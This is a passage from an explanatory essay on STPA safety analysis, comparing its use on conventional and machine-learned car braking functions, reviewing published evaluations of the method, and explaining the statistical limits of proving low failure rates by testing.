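The analysts first list the losses, which are any outcomes that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, damage or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which must describe the state of the whole system. "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard, whereas "brake failure" is only a possible cause of one. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, in this case that the aircraft must keep a safe distance from objects on the ground.

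The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what. Commands run down from the flight crew to the brake computer to the wheel brakes, and feedback runs back up. The diagram shows functions rather than wiring, and it can start with a single controller, command and process. Drawing it may immediately expose a problem, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part. Uber and Volvo knew they had such a conflict and removed it by switching off one of the controllers, which also removed a protection.

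For each command, the analysts then look for unsafe control actions, which take four forms.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not brake after landing |
| Given | The computer brakes during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer brakes too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

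Each entry must state the actual situation that makes the command unsafe, not what the controller takes the situation to be. For example, analysts should write "The computer brakes during a normal takeoff" rather than "The computer brakes when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because the second version includes a cause, and causes belong in the next step. Analysts also keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work when it is needed. Under this rule, they could not have dismissed an unwanted MCAS command on the grounds that a pilot would probably correct it.

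In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen or why a correct command might have no effect. An unsafe control action may come from a controller failure, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller or a wrong process model. For example, the brake computer may fail to brake after landing because its process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has already stopped. This can happen if the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid function is working.

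The quality of the scenarios depends heavily on what the analysts know and think of. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

### One analysis of both braking systems

Versions A and B of the braking function can share most of an STPA. The losses are death or injury, and damage to property. Two hazards are enough for a short analysis:

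- H-1: The car is too close to a person or object ahead to stop in time.
- H-2: The car slows more sharply than the traffic behind it can.

The control structure has three controllers.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What its process model must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Steer, brake, accelerate, override | View of the road, feel of the car | Whether a collision is close |
| Braking computer | Full braking | Distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead, position of the accelerator | Whether anything is within braking distance, and whether the driver is overriding |
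| Brake controller | Pressure at the wheels | Pressure and speed | How hard the car is braking |

So far, the analysis is the same for both versions, including the unsafe control actions. The radar in version A and the camera and detector in version B supply the same feedback, and Leveson and Thomas advise leaving individual sensors out until the fourth step.

| | Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
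|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Not given | The computer does not command braking when a pedestrian is within braking distance and the driver has not reacted | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | Given | The computer commands full braking when nothing is within braking distance and another car is close behind | H-2 |
| UCA-3 | Too late | The computer first commands braking when a pedestrian is already closer than the braking distance | H-1 |
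| UCA-4 | Stopped too soon | The computer stops commanding braking while the car is still moving towards a pedestrian | H-1 |
| UCA-5 | Given | The driver presses the accelerator hard when a pedestrian is within braking distance | H-1 |

These entries don't mention radar, cameras or training, because they describe what is actually on the road and what the controller does about it.

Some of the loss scenarios are also the same. Analysing UCA-4 reveals a flaw in the distance rule, which both versions use. The rule is based on a braking deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. If the brakes achieve 9, a car that starts braking at 50 kilometres per hour still has 3 metres left when it has slowed to about 20 kilometres per hour. That is just more than the rule requires, so the computer releases the brakes with a pedestrian straight ahead. It will command braking again almost at once, but the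 brakes then need another 0.2 seconds to take hold. The remedy is to keep braking until the car has stopped or the driver overrides the function.

Braking that is weaker than the rule assumes is more dangerous. On a wet road with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would still begin to brake only 15 metres from the pedestrian, and would hit them at about 35 kilometres per hour. An analyst can find this scenario by asking how the process model could be wrong, since the assumed deceleration is part of that model.

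The analyses diverge when the analysts ask why the computer might have no record of a pedestrian who is there. The table gives possible scenarios for UCA-1.

| Source of the problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The radar reports a fixed long distance | The camera keeps sending the same image |
| Misinterpreted signal | A threshold meant to remove stray echoes also removes the weak echo from a small child | The detector gives a man in a dark coat too low a score |
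| Reason for the misinterpretation | An engineer set the threshold after tests with adults only | The training images show few dark coats at dusk, or the scene is unfamiliar in some other way |
| No signal | A van hides the pedestrian | A van hides the pedestrian |

In ISO 21448's terms, the dark coat is a triggering condition. The reason given for version A is firmer than the one for version B, because an engineer can look up the threshold, measure a child's echo and confirm that the code discards it. For version B, the shortage of dark coats in the training images is only a plausible guess. If the developers add more such images and the detector then finds this man, they still won't know which other coats it misses.

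Leveson and Thomas require analysts to keep asking why the feedback is wrong, because engineers cannot prevent wrong feedback without understanding its causes. They mark one of their draft scenarios "This scenario needs to be finished", and then finish it. For version B, analysts might have to leave many scenarios unfinished.

The analysis also exposes a difference that better training on pedestrians would not remove. H-1 covers objects as well as people, but version B's detector looks only for pedestrians, so the computer receives no feedback about a lorry parked in the lane. The designers would have to add a sensor, train the detector to find other objects, or state clearly that the function protects only pedestrians.

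### One constraint, different evidence

Inverting UCA-1 gives the constraint that the computer must command full braking whenever a pedestrian is within braking distance, unless the driver has already reacted or overrides the function. The constraint applies to both versions, but engineers need different evidence to show that each one meets it.

| What engineers have to show | Evidence for version A | Evidence for version B |
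|---|---|---|
| The code applies the distance rule correctly | Code review, tests on both sides of the limit, MC/DC | The same |
| The distance is accurate | Radar readings compared with measured distances | Estimates from the images compared with measured distances |
| Pedestrians register in time | Echoes from people of different sizes and at different angles, compared with the threshold | Tests on labelled image sequences and in staged encounters, with varied light, clothing and posture, and checks of the training data |
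| Sensor faults do not go unnoticed | FMEA of the radar, fault injection | FMEA of the camera, fault injection |

Version A also needs measurements, since nobody can prove from the code alone that a child returns a strong enough echo. But engineers know which physical quantities affect an echo, so they can test the extremes and have good reason to expect acceptable results in between. For version B, almost anything that changes the image could affect the result, so developers have to choose which variations to test without a theory for judging when they have tested enough.

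### The case for a common method

Because unsafe control actions describe the actual situation, they do not depend on how engineers build the controller. If a manufacturer replaces version A's radar with version B's camera, its analysts can keep the first three steps and concentrate on the new loss scenarios. Nolte and colleagues see the same advantage in analysing the whole vehicle's behaviour before deciding how to implement it.

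Using one analysis for both kinds of system also draws engineers' attention to the conventional parts around a learned component. In the Uber case, the problems with those parts included the one-second delay, the missing alert and the disabled factory brakes. Engineers could have identified all three as dangerous just by assuming that the perception software would sometimes be wrong, without knowing how it classified objects.

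Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, treat machine-learning models in software generally as inherently unreliable components and use a modified STPA to design safeguards around them. For an example chatbot that recommends hiking trails, they used a language model to help list 20 groups of people and organizations with a stake in the system, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions.

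The example shows that analysts can apply the steps to a system built around a learned model, but it does not test whether doing so makes the system safer. Fifty hazards is far more than Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some of them, such as the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, are missing remedies rather than hazards. Hong and colleagues used a language model partly because STPA takes so much labour and expertise, but people still have to judge which of the model's suggestions matter.

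### What a list of constraints leaves open

An STPA produces a list of constraints and of ways the system might violate them. The constraint derived from UCA-1 is that the computer must brake whenever a pedestrian is within braking distance, and no detector will achieve this every time. Somebody has to decide how often it may fail, but STPA provides no basis for that decision because it is a worst-case method that deliberately leaves out likelihoods. The analysis of version B lists both a frozen camera image and a misread dark coat, even if one is a thousand times more common than the other. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but either of these could lead to a death.

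This gap matters less for version A, because engineers can rely on an established development process instead of a failure rate. There is no such agreed process for the learned detector in version B, so its developers need the calculations in ISO 21448, or similar ones, to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also need tests to show that the detector performs as well as the calculations assume.

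The list of unsafe control actions may also be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas call the four forms these can take "provably complete", and it is hard to think of a fifth, but nobody has a complete list of the contexts in which a command could be unsafe, especially on open roads. General wording reduces this problem. UCA-1 covers a woman pushing a bicycle across the road even if no analyst imagined her, because she is a pedestrian within braking distance. But the loss scenarios and tests have to be more specific, so an analyst who does not think of her when writing them may never find out that the detector misses her.

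Control structures also leave out most purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire might spread. For example, a diagram of commands and feedback doesn't show that ice could cover two radars at the same time. Analysts might still think of this when they write loss scenarios, but searching a fault tree for common causes is a more direct way to find it. So even for conventional systems, STPA works best alongside older methods.

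### When one network does everything

Version B is a fairly easy case because its learned part has one narrow task. A hypothetical version C would use an "end-to-end" controller, in which a single network takes in the camera images and sets the brake pressure, with no boxes, distances or written rule in between.

Analysts can still draw the outer control loop, with the network as the controller, brake pressure as its command and the car as the controlled process. This meets Leveson and Thomas's minimum for starting the analysis. The losses and hazards stay the same. The analysts keep the existing unsafe control actions but must add braking that is too weak, because the network can now command any pressure.

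The loss scenarios are the part of the analysis that version C weakens most. If version B fails to brake, engineers can check whether the detector missed the pedestrian, the code miscalculated the distance or the rule used too high a value for grip, and each fault has its own remedy. In version C, they can't separate the process model from the control algorithm. The NTSB could reconstruct Uber's errors almost second by second because the software recorded a class and a predicted path for the object it was tracking. A single network might have recorded only a series of images and brake pressures.

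Analysts therefore have to learn how such a controller works mainly from its behaviour. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) keep the first step of STPA but divide the controller's task into phases instead of drawing its internal structure. They look for loss scenarios by experiment. Experiments can reveal failures only under the conditions tested, but an analyst who reads version B's distance rule can find the wet-road problem without driving on a wet road.

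STPA has always covered human controllers, even though analysts can't diagram how a person's brain works. To identify what a pilot might believe, analysts can interview pilots and draw on decades of research into human error. The NTSB used such research to explain the Tempe operator's behaviour as automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully than they should, especially if it rarely fails. But engineers have no comparable body of knowledge about how a particular neural network will fail.

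But the designers can put version C inside a control structure they understand better. Version A's radar and distance rule could run beside the network and brake if the network does not. The car would then have two controllers for one set of brakes, and the designers would have to decide which takes priority. Uber and Volvo did this after the crash. Uber changed the frequency of its radars, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking.

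## How well has interaction-based analysis performed in studies?

STPA explains the Boeing and Uber accidents well, but analysts who already know how an accident happened also know where to look. A fairer test is to give analysts a design with no known accident and compare their findings with those of others using an older method. Researchers have run a few such comparisons on conventional systems. For systems with learned components, they have mostly published demonstrations, in which a team applies the method once and describes the result.

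### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. They randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software. They did not know which method the researchers expected to do best.

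| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Groups using STPA found the largest share of the requirements and took the longest. Their share was about 36 per cent higher than that of groups using FMEA, and they took about 23 per cent longer, so they also found more requirements per minute. The students considered the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, although there were only three group results for each method.

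The share of requirements found compares how much the groups wrote, but does not measure what they all missed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it "recall", which normally means the proportion of all the correct items that somebody found. But nobody had a list of all the correct requirements, so the total was whatever the groups wrote down. The three averages add up to exactly 100 per cent, which suggests that the researchers added the three lists together and counted a requirement twice if two groups found it. In that case, three methods that each found everything would each score 33 per cent.

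The share of types covered is probably the better measure, because a long list of similar requirements does not raise it. Types included missing inputs, wrong outputs and missing feedback. On this measure, STPA was only 7 percentage points ahead of FMEA.

### Two analysts and one collision avoidance system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used more experienced analysts but only one for each method. One had already applied STPA to a forward collision avoidance system for an earlier study. The other, who had 20 years of industry experience, then applied FMEA to the same system without looking at the earlier results. The system resembles the braking example but is more elaborate. It detects objects with radar, a camera and motion sensors, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. The analysts had no time limit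 and spent about the same amount of time.

The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21. Many of these were missing or wrong signals, which Leveson and Thomas would treat as causes of a hazard. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 hazards that both analysts found, 9 that only the STPA analyst found and 8 that only the FMEA analyst found. In their table matching the individual hazards, however, two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries, so 11 STPA hazards have a match and 11 do not.

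Neither method found everything, and some of the omissions were serious. The FMEA analyst missed unnecessary braking caused by a false collision signal. The STPA analyst missed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which the FMEA analyst had given a risk score of 80 out of 125, the highest in the FMEA.

Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type, to test the claim that STPA is better at finding problems with software and interactions. Most of the hazards that only one analyst found involved software, whichever method that analyst used. Only the STPA analyst found interaction hazards that the other missed, but there were just two. STPA had a clearer advantage in explaining causes, because it led the analyst to consider delayed and corrupted messages more consistently.

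Neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system may not involve much human input. But the driver can intervene during automatic braking, which switches the system off for that situation. The short STPA of versions A and B included a driver who presses the accelerator at the wrong moment, so an analyst who treats the driver as a controller can find such errors with the method.

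The overlap between the lists allows a rough guess at how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second. Here, the STPA analyst "caught" 22 hazards. The FMEA analyst caught 19, if each pair of entries that matches a single STPA hazard counts once, and 11 of them were also on the STPA list. The estimated total is

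22 × 19 / 11 = 38

Together the analysts found 30 hazards, which would leave about eight undiscovered. This estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the two searches were independent. It is too low if some hazards are obvious to everyone, and too high if the analysts used methods that find different kinds of hazards.

Each method also had only one analyst, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the analyst. Sulaman and colleagues conclude only that the two methods complemented each other well.

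Other comparisons have favoured STPA more strongly. Sulaman and colleagues describe one in which STPA identified all the causes in the fault trees used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft, as well as others. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, analysts using STPA identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. The official analyses also came first, which may have given the analysts using STPA an advantage.

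*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* likewise concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, in which analysts ask what would happen if each function of a system failed. The comparisons give a fairly good reason to use STPA on conventional systems, but little reason to stop using FMEA.

### Google's pilot

Google has tried STPA on a different problem, the reliability of its online services. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), two engineers worked part-time for five months on a pilot study and identified defects. The published account claimed that finding the defects in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

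If "part-time" means half of each engineer's hours, the pilot took about five months of one person's work, which is little effort if it could have prevented four major incidents. But to prevent them, Google would have had to do the analysis earlier, notice the same defects without knowing about the incidents, and fix those defects in time. Two good engineers who spent five months reviewing the same services in some other way might also have found the defects. The incidents concerned service reliability, so the pilot is only indirect evidence about preventing injuries.

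Google has continued to use the approach and describes STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, as a new way for its reliability engineers to think about why incidents occur. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) discusses using it to make the company's production systems more resilient. Google's continued investment suggests that its engineers find the method useful, but a measured fall in incidents would be much stronger evidence.

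A smaller project at Google shows how little time an STPA can take. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI and adapts it for different divisions. Three people each spent about an hour a week on it for four months, roughly 50 hours in total. The presentation describes the result as accurate but "not exhaustive". That may be good enough for a training programme, where an overlooked problem wastes some time, but a car's safety case needs a stronger claim about what the analysts have covered.

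### A learned drone controller

Senczyszyn and colleagues tested RL-STPA, their modified version of STPA, on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They used reinforcement learning over 20 million time steps to train its controller to handle the whole flight. One of the three hazards in the analysis was flying closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle.

The researchers divided the flight into three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance. In each run, the drone had to fly from one side of a tree to a point on the other. The researchers watched 20 runs in calm air and then introduced perturbations, which are changes in conditions meant to expose weaknesses. The table gives the results with a single tree.

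| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The success rate was 90 per cent with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most of the failures to an unsafe control action in which the drone's movement to avoid an obstacle was too weak or too strong. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles that do not vary in size.

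The results do not support that conclusion. At 4.5 metres per second, the drone failed in one run out of 20. In calm air, it also sometimes came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which counts as a hazard in the analysis. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

STPA helped define what the tests should measure. The success rate in calm air was perfect, and only the minimum distance showed that the drone was flying too close to the tree. STPA may not have been needed to find the problem with wind, since many engineers would test a drone in wind anyway. Senczyszyn and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary testing.

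The experiment also did not show why the network's avoidance movements were the wrong strength. The researchers suspected that it had been trained with too little wind, so they added training stages with increasingly strong wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results of this retraining for a later paper. Those results will matter because a drone that copes better with wind may have become worse at something else.

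### Three AI systems and a robot for breast screening

In an earlier study, *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested whether STPA could be used on AI systems without major changes. They applied it to a linear regression model meant to predict sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system, and a text-to-image generator. They counted any violation of something a stakeholder values as a loss, so the analysis could include psychological and social harm as well as injury.

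Rismani and colleagues concluded that the main concepts and steps of STPA apply to AI systems with a few adaptations. They wrote a guideline called PHASE for people without training in system safety, and clarified its language after four people commented on an early draft they had tried. Their work is reasonable evidence that people can carry out an STPA of an AI system. But the researchers judged the benefits largely by reflecting on their own analyses, which does not show whether another method would have found more.

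Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used STPA alongside an older method in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. They are developing a two-armed robot to support patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. The radiation prevents radiographers from holding the patients themselves. The robot estimates a patient's posture with thermal sensors and adjusts its grip with force sensors.

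The team worked with clinicians and patient representatives to describe the procedure in eight stages. They then looked for technical and procedural faults using SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems. SHARD's five guide words are "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". They used STPA only for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient. For example, a radiographer might accept a posture before the patient is steady, or a patient might move away before the arms have returned to a safe position.

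The team refined all 19 original requirements and added eight. One new requirement is that the X-ray stay locked until the patient is steady, the arms are still, and both the patient and the radiographer have agreed to proceed. The table shows which method led to the changes.

| Source of the change | Refined requirements | New requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD only | 10 | 3 |
| STPA only | 4 | 3 |
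| Both | 5 | 2 |

These numbers do not show which method is better, because the team gave each a different job. Stefanakos and colleagues argue that either method alone would probably have missed some of the hazards. This is plausible, but testing it would require applying one method to the whole procedure. The team also worked from a model of the procedure, so they do not yet know whether the new requirements prevent mistakes in a clinic.

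The study is more informative about people working with robots than about machine learning. Wrong values often came from configuration, calibration or threshold errors, which conventional software can also have. A rule that the patient must be steady before the X-ray is useful no matter how the robot estimates posture, but engineers still have to find out how often that estimate is wrong.

### An alternative for teams of people and machines

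*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) also examines interactions, but starts from the information that people and machines exchange. It describes the person and the machine as two linked loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Analysts ask how each exchange of information between the loops could go wrong, then trace each problem to its causes and effects.

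Two sets of prompts help them do this. One concerns whether people use the machine's output as its designers intended, and covers misuse, abuse and disuse. The other consists of six questions about the machine:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable answer? |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable answers follow a pattern? |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same answer? |
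| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the answer a lot? |
| Uncertainty | How does the machine handle doubtful inputs and report its own confidence? |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the intended conditions? |

Their example is an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller after an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. If small changes in the data keep altering the recommendation, the controller may not have time to understand it. The controller might then start ignoring the system, even when it is right, or follow its advice without understanding it.

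The six questions are more specific to learned components than STPA's four forms of unsafe control action. For version B of the braking function, the stability question leads an analyst directly to the possibility that the detector's score for the same pedestrian drops sharply from one image to the next. An analyst using STPA could also find this problem when writing loss scenarios, but without a prompt. The questions would therefore fit well into the last step of an STPA.

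Larwood and colleagues do not test whether their prompts help analysts find more problems, and they say the method is not meant to replace established safety analysis. Because it focuses on exchanges between people and machines, it is less suitable for problems between two machines, such as the conflict between Uber's software and Volvo's emergency braking.

### How much depends on the analyst

An STPA depends heavily on how analysts draw the control structure, and drawing it well is hard to teach. Google found that choosing the right level of abstraction was a major challenge in a two-day workshop. An analyst who draws version B's braking computer as a single box may never ask what happens between the detector and the distance rule, while one who draws every software module may run out of time before analyzing the driver.

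The results of other methods also depend on the analyst. Sulaman and colleagues cite Redmill, who considered it highly likely that two risk analysts would reach different results from the same information. To measure this variation, several teams would have to apply the same method to the same system. Sulaman and colleagues suggest using two or more teams of three or four analysts each, but in their study and the Stuttgart experiment, only one analyst or group used each method on each system.

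There is also no agreed test of whether an analysis is complete. Sulaman and colleagues propose that experienced analysts compile a comprehensive list of hazards that others could check their results against. This would be better than only comparing analysts' results with each other, but the list would still omit any hazards the experienced analysts had missed.

Another weakness is that researchers often evaluate their own methods. Senczyszyn and colleagues, Rismani and colleagues, and Stefanakos and colleagues all tested methods or combinations of methods that they had devised. People who design a method know how to get the most out of it, and they have little reason to publish a case where it found nothing new. The Stuttgart students were at least unaware of the hypotheses, but blind trials with experienced analysts would be more convincing.

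### Can ranking shorten the list?

STPA can also produce more results than engineers can deal with at once. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied STPA to planned flights by eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. The analysis covered six controllers, from the British aviation regulator down to the pilot, and identified 318 unsafe control actions. A ranking scheme rated 110 of them high priority.

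One part of the score is the severity of the worst loss, rated from 1 to 20, multiplied by the rank of the controller, which ranges from 1 for the pilot to 6 for the regulator. For example, an aerodrome might keep an aircraft waiting in the air until its battery runs out. The severity is 20 because people could die, and the aerodrome's rank is 3, so this part of the score is 60. Experts separately score each unsafe control action on five criteria, including how hard it is to detect and whether existing regulations deal with it.

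The controller's rank can distort the result. A regulator's action that causes minor damage to an aircraft scores 5 × 6 = 30, while a pilot's action that kills everyone on board scores 20 × 1 = 20. El Badaoui and colleagues justify the ranks on the grounds that a regulator's decision can affect many operators at once. That justifies taking regulators' mistakes seriously, but it does not make minor damage worse than a fatal crash. The experts' scores may correct some of these cases.

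To make the experts' scores less subjective, the researchers varied each one at random by up to 10 per cent, repeated this 1,000 times and checked how the ranking changed. But the experts rate most criteria as 1, 2 or 3, so even a one-point disagreement between two experts changes a rating by at least 33 per cent, which is more than the simulation covers. The simulation can identify rankings that depend on tiny differences in the scores, but it cannot show that the experts are right.

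El Badaoui and colleagues accept that all 318 unsafe control actions are relevant and need further consideration. The ranking helps engineers decide where to start when time is limited, but ignoring the remaining 208 would be risky.

### Help from language models

Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the work, because STPA divides the analysis into systematic steps. A model can go through every command and propose ways in which it could be missing, mistimed or wrong. Human experts would then have less work to do and could spend more of their time judging the proposals.

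There is little evidence so far on how reliably language models help identify hazards. One helped Hong and colleagues think of new hazards for their hiking chatbot, but the resulting list of 1,159 does not show how many important hazards they missed.

Checking the suggestions also takes time. At five minutes each, 1,159 hazards would take about 97 hours, nearly twice as long as the whole analysis of Google's training programme. It is probably safest for people to finish their own analysis first and then check a model's suggestions for anything they missed, so that they don't rely on it to find every hazard.

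### The missing comparison

None of these studies applied the same method to conventional and learned versions of one system. Sulaman and colleagues analysed a conventional system. Senczyszyn and colleagues contrast their drone with conventional ones, where engineers can divide the control software into separate modules, but they did not analyse a conventional drone. Rismani and colleagues analysed a simple regression and an image generator, but these serve such different purposes that the application could explain any difference in the results.

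The case for using one method on both kinds of system therefore rests on reasoning and separate examples. Versions A and B of the braking function could be used to test it directly. Someone not involved in the analysis would first plant known flaws in the designs. Both versions could have a distance rule that assumes a dry road. Version A could also have a radar threshold that removes the echo from a small child, and version B could have training images with very few dark coats. Several teams would then analyse version A and several others version B, with the same instructions and amount of time.

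If STPA works equally well on the parts the two versions share, teams should find the wet-road problem about equally often in both. The other flaws would test whether teams can trace a missed pedestrian to its cause as well in a learned component as in a conventional one. Teams would probably do worse with the learned component, because they would have to guess which gaps in the training images matter.

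## How much can testing and redundant design prove?

An STPA lists the ways version B of the braking function could miss a pedestrian, but developers still have to show that it rarely does. The most direct way is to drive the car a long distance and count the failures. This is impractical for very low failure rates, so developers also use earlier evidence, near misses and simulation. They can also design the car so that several parts have to fail together before anyone is in danger.

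### The distance a test needs

Suppose failures occur at random, on average once every m kilometres. The probability of driving d kilometres without a failure is then e^(−d/m). To claim with confidence C that the mean distance is at least m, developers choose d so that a car with a shorter mean distance would pass the test with a probability of at most 1 − C:

e^(−d/m) = 1 − C, so d = −ln(1 − C) × m

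For 95 per cent confidence, a test without failures has to be about three times as long as the claimed mean distance between failures, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. To show a mean of 3.85 million kilometres, the car has to cover about 11.5 million kilometres without a failure. If it fails once, the required total rises to about 18.3 million kilometres.

A car that only just meets the target has a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, while one that is ten times better has a 74 per cent chance. In practice, developers need a car much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing.

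The same formula works for hours. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion hours, so the test takes about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. Ten thousand cars running day and night would need 34 years.

### How an update or a new city can undo the result

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that testers notice every failure. It also assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use.

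A software update violates the first assumption. A hundred test cars, each driving 300 kilometres a day, need just over a year to cover 11.5 million kilometres. If the developers retrain the detector during that year, the new network may miss people the old one detected. The earlier kilometres count only if the developers can show that the new version is at least as safe, which they cannot do from the test itself.

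Recordings help with part of this problem. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. Engineers record the sensor data from test-track experiments and run each new software version on the recordings instead of repeating the experiments. This is a good way to check how early a detector finds an obstacle, but it is less useful for checking driving decisions, because a car that braked earlier would have recorded different images from then on.

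The test result may no longer hold in new surroundings, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a car fails once in 10 million kilometres on dry roads and once in 100,000 kilometres on snow. If 1 per cent of its driving is on snow, it fails about once in 5 million kilometres, which meets the target of no more than one failure in 3.85 million kilometres. In a colder city where 10 per cent of the driving is on snow, the same car fails about once in 920,000 kilometres.

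Software engineers call the mix of conditions in which a system is used its "operational profile". *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that testing against such a profile is established practice for conventional software but was still at an early stage for learned components. For version B, the profile would have to cover everything that can change an image.

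### An old limit

The problem predates driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

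Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined reliability growth models. Engineers use these to predict a program's failure rate from how quickly it has improved as they removed bugs. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

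Systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 1.3 years for a system that handles one input a day and can be tested with ten a second. The exception doesn't cover flight controls or driverless cars, which process many inputs every second.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They showed that if an assessor starts with no reason to favour any particular failure rate, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the assessor should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

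According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate software at SIL 4, its most demanding level, but also says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Makers of conventional software therefore rely mainly on a careful development process, and developers of learned components have only a weaker substitute for that process.

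### Starting from earlier evidence

The formula for d leaves out what the developers knew before the test. Bayesian inference lets them include it. They first assign a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the developers update them with the test results. The prior is hard to justify, and an optimistic one can produce almost any answer.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the car fails no more than once in 10 million kilometres", rather than a full prior distribution. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion after a test without failures.

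In this case, the worst prior puts the 90 per cent at exactly one failure in 10m kilometres and the other 10 per cent just on the wrong side of the target, at one failure in m. After d kilometres without a failure, the probability that the car meets the target is at least

0.9e^(−d/10m) / (0.9e^(−d/10m) + 0.1e^(−d/m))

This reaches 95 per cent when d is about 0.83m. For the target of 3.85 million kilometres, the result depends heavily on the starting belief:

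| Starting belief that the car is ten times better than the target | Failure-free distance needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.6 million km |
| 80% | 6.7 million km |
| 90% | 3.2 million km |

A well-founded belief of 90 per cent saves almost three quarters of the original 11.5 million kilometres, while a belief of 50 per cent saves nothing. Even with a belief of 90 per cent, showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 830 million hours.

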